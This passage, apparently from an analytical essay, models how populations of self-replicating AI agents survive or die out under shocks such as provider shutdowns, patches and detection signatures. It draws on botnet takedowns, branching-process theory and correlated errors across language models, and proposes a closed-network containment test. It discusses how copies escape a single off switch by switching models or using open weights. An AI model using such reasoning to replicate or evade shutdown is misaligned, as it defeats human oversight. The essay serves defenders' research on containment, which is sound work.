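However, shocks do not always doom a population. Lande was correcting ecologists who had overestimated the danger by assuming that long-run growth was negative. If each shock removed 86.5% of the copies described above and shocks came less often than once every nine months, doubling the maximum population would more than double its survival time.

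### Which shocks hit every copy

| Event | What the copies have to share | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| A provider withdraws a hosted model | The provider's servers | Copies that can switch to another model |
| A vendor patches a flaw | A way into new hosts | Copies already running, and those that know another way in |
| Security companies distribute a detection signature | A recognisable file or pattern of behaviour | Copies on hosts without the scanner, and those that leave different traces |

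Withdrawing a hosted model comes closest to a total shock. A provider that can distinguish copies from customers can close all the copies' accounts at once. Otherwise it has to cut off everyone who uses the model, which is so costly that it might hesitate while the population grew. When many agents stopped simultaneously during the July incident at OpenAI, the effect was similar, but the notes remained, and agents running a different model later used them.

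A patch mainly lowers b, because it stops new infections but leaves existing copies running. It acts as a common shock only if many owners install it at about the same time. The isolation setting that blocked AgentWorm could be such a shock if developers made it the default, as Zhang and colleagues urge, but it would lower R only gradually if a few owners switched it on each month. The attack also worked on other agent frameworks, which a fix by one developer would not protect.

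Nobody can revoke open weights once people have downloaded them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* calls centralised controls such as service refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that runs its own model. Air and colleagues write that once an agent leaves its original infrastructure and starts replicating, "there is no single off switch". Both claims are right about the model's developer, but other common shocks remain possible, because copies of an open model may rent machines from the same cloud company, depend on the same flaw or be recognisable by the same large file. The relevant family is the group of copies that one event can remove, which may be larger or smaller than the group that runs one model.

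### Agents that can change models

*Personality self replicators* discusses agents that consist of a few text files and an open-source framework, and that spread without moving any weights. According to the post, they would probably be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, though they rely more on outside resources than copies that carry their own weights.

Whether one provider could stop the copies depends on how easily they can switch to another model. An agent with working accounts at three companies, or with an open-weight model as a fallback, loses only some time when one company cuts it off. In the one-family example, the population would survive in the long run if more than one copy in 512 switched after each shock.

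The main counterargument is that few companies offer models capable enough for long, unsupervised tasks. If those companies shared information and acted together, the agents might have no capable model left to use. This argument has weakened since early 2026, because an open-weight model has now completed the replication sequence in Anthropic's simplified test. But if a provider's shutdown forced the agents onto a weaker model, R could still fall below the threshold of one without the provider directly removing any copies.

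*persona self replication experiment*, an informal forum post, reports moving a persona from one model to others "with decent fidelity". The move required further training of the receiving models and help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about replication, because a persona may still be recognisable after the move but be unable to start more copies. Agents made of text files need no such training, but nobody has measured how well they can still replicate after a change of model.

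### WannaCry, Emotet and peer-to-peer botnets

In May 2017, one action stopped almost all copies of the WannaCry worm from spreading. Before spreading, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it stopped if it received an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, which set b to zero for every copy that could reach it but repaired no machines. Versions without the check soon appeared, and a WannaCry variant halted production at the chipmaker TSMC more than a year later.

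Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, resembles the two-family example. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its control servers and used them to send infected machines an update that uninstalled Emotet in April. This shock removed nearly all copies of Emotet but did not affect TrickBot, a different botnet. In November, machines infected with TrickBot began to install Emotet again.

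The machines in a peer-to-peer botnet pass commands to one another, so the police have no central server to seize. Security companies disabled versions of one such botnet, Kelihos, in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and its operators built a new version each time. Kelihos ended in 2017, after police in Spain arrested its operator. In 2013, Symantec cut off about half a million of the 1.9 million machines in another botnet, ZeroAccess. A growing botnet could replace a loss of that size in less than half the time it takes to double.

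These botnets were decentralised but still vulnerable to shocks that hit all their machines at once. Defenders were able to disable whole versions of Kelihos because its machines all trusted the same kind of message from their peers. AI copies that share discoveries over one channel might have a similar weakness.

These cases are stronger evidence that malware can recover from partial shocks than that AI copies could. People wrote the new versions of WannaCry, reinstalled Emotet and rebuilt Kelihos. AI copies would have to do such work themselves or find people willing to do it. However, arresting an operator would not stop AI copies that no longer need one, though it can end a botnet that does.

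### Shared mistakes across language models

If different models make the same mistakes, a population of several model families may be less diverse than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

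Using models from different companies helped only a little. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company was associated with about seven more percentage points of agreement, and sharing a basic architecture with about eight. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities, so using better models may reduce diversity.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better sign of independence than the company name. They measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them together and separately, then compared the models' mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where zero is the level of shared failure expected by chance and one is the maximum, the most similar pairs of models averaged 0.167 and the most different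 averaged 0.086. The most different pairs therefore had about half the excess of shared mistakes, but still more than chance would predict.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident errors, but it used only 46 science questions, and one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

Two models that give the same wrong answers won't necessarily be shut down together. They could run on servers whose owners never act together, while two very different models could lose access on the same day because one company hosts both. The agreement rates also count only questions that both models got wrong. They can't replace the overlap in the two-family table, which is the chance that a shock to one family also hits the other.

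Similarities between models matter more for shocks that work through the copies' behaviour. If copies of several models fall for the same decoy or leave the same traces, one detection rule could catch them all. Wu and colleagues gave four models unfinished unsafe work, which influenced all of them, but not equally. If a defender used such an input to make copies stop, many copies of the less susceptible models would survive.

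*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) shows why shared errors may matter less to replicators than to groups that vote. When its 15 models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A committee can't make use of that unless it can tell which model to trust. A replicating population doesn't need to, because if one family finds a way around an obstacle, its copies multiply while the others disappear. This advantage shrinks if the other families' failures alert defenders before the successful family has spread.

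### One decisive action or many partial ones

A population of copies that depends on one hosted model could disappear in a day if the provider cut off access, whatever its size or R, which is more abrupt than how an ordinary epidemic ends. If no copy can switch to another model and the provider acts before the copies acquire open weights, the decision to cut off access matters more than a small change in b or d.

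When shocks leave survivors, the population's fate depends on whether growth between shocks makes up for the losses over time. Even then, it can die out abruptly. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) studies populations exactly at the threshold, where the average of ln R is zero. If extreme conditions are common enough, extinction typically comes from a single very bad generation while the population is still enormous. The theorem requires fluctuations in ln R so extreme that their variance is infinite, and the thousandfold shocks in the example don't meet that condition. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a population's safety by its recent size.

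For open-weight models, a contest between defenders and copies seems more likely than a one-sided outcome, especially if copies of different models can install one another, as in the mixed swarms that Anthropic's researchers consider possible. Defenders could still gain a decisive advantage by shutting down copies from several model families at once, but this would require cooperation between cloud companies, model providers and host owners. Defenders also learn gradually, which raises the removal rate between shocks and would help them in either case.

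### Estimating how far shocks overlap

Investigators could rarely tell from past shocks alone which side of the threshold a population is on. In the one-family example, long-run growth turns negative when shocks strike in more than 9.1% of generations, and distinguishing a rate of 9.1% from 10% would take thousands of generations. The share of copies that survives a shock is easier to measure, because one well-documented event can be enough.

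Investigators of any large loss would need to know which copies disappeared and the model, provider, host and entry method each had used. If the losses cluster by provider, using different models gives the copies little protection. If they cluster by model even across providers, a trace or error shared by copies of that model probably caused them. Providers could also run drills with harmless agents to measure how long a shutdown takes and how many accounts it misses.

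A test on a closed network could start with two open-weight families and one hosted model. Researchers would withdraw the hosted model without warning, then apply a detection signature developed from only one of the open families. After each action, they would record how many copies survived, whether the survivors reinstalled the lost family and how long the population took to recover. They would repeat the test on a second network where the families couldn't install one another. If diversity protects the population as the two-family example suggests, the first network should recover much more often than the second.
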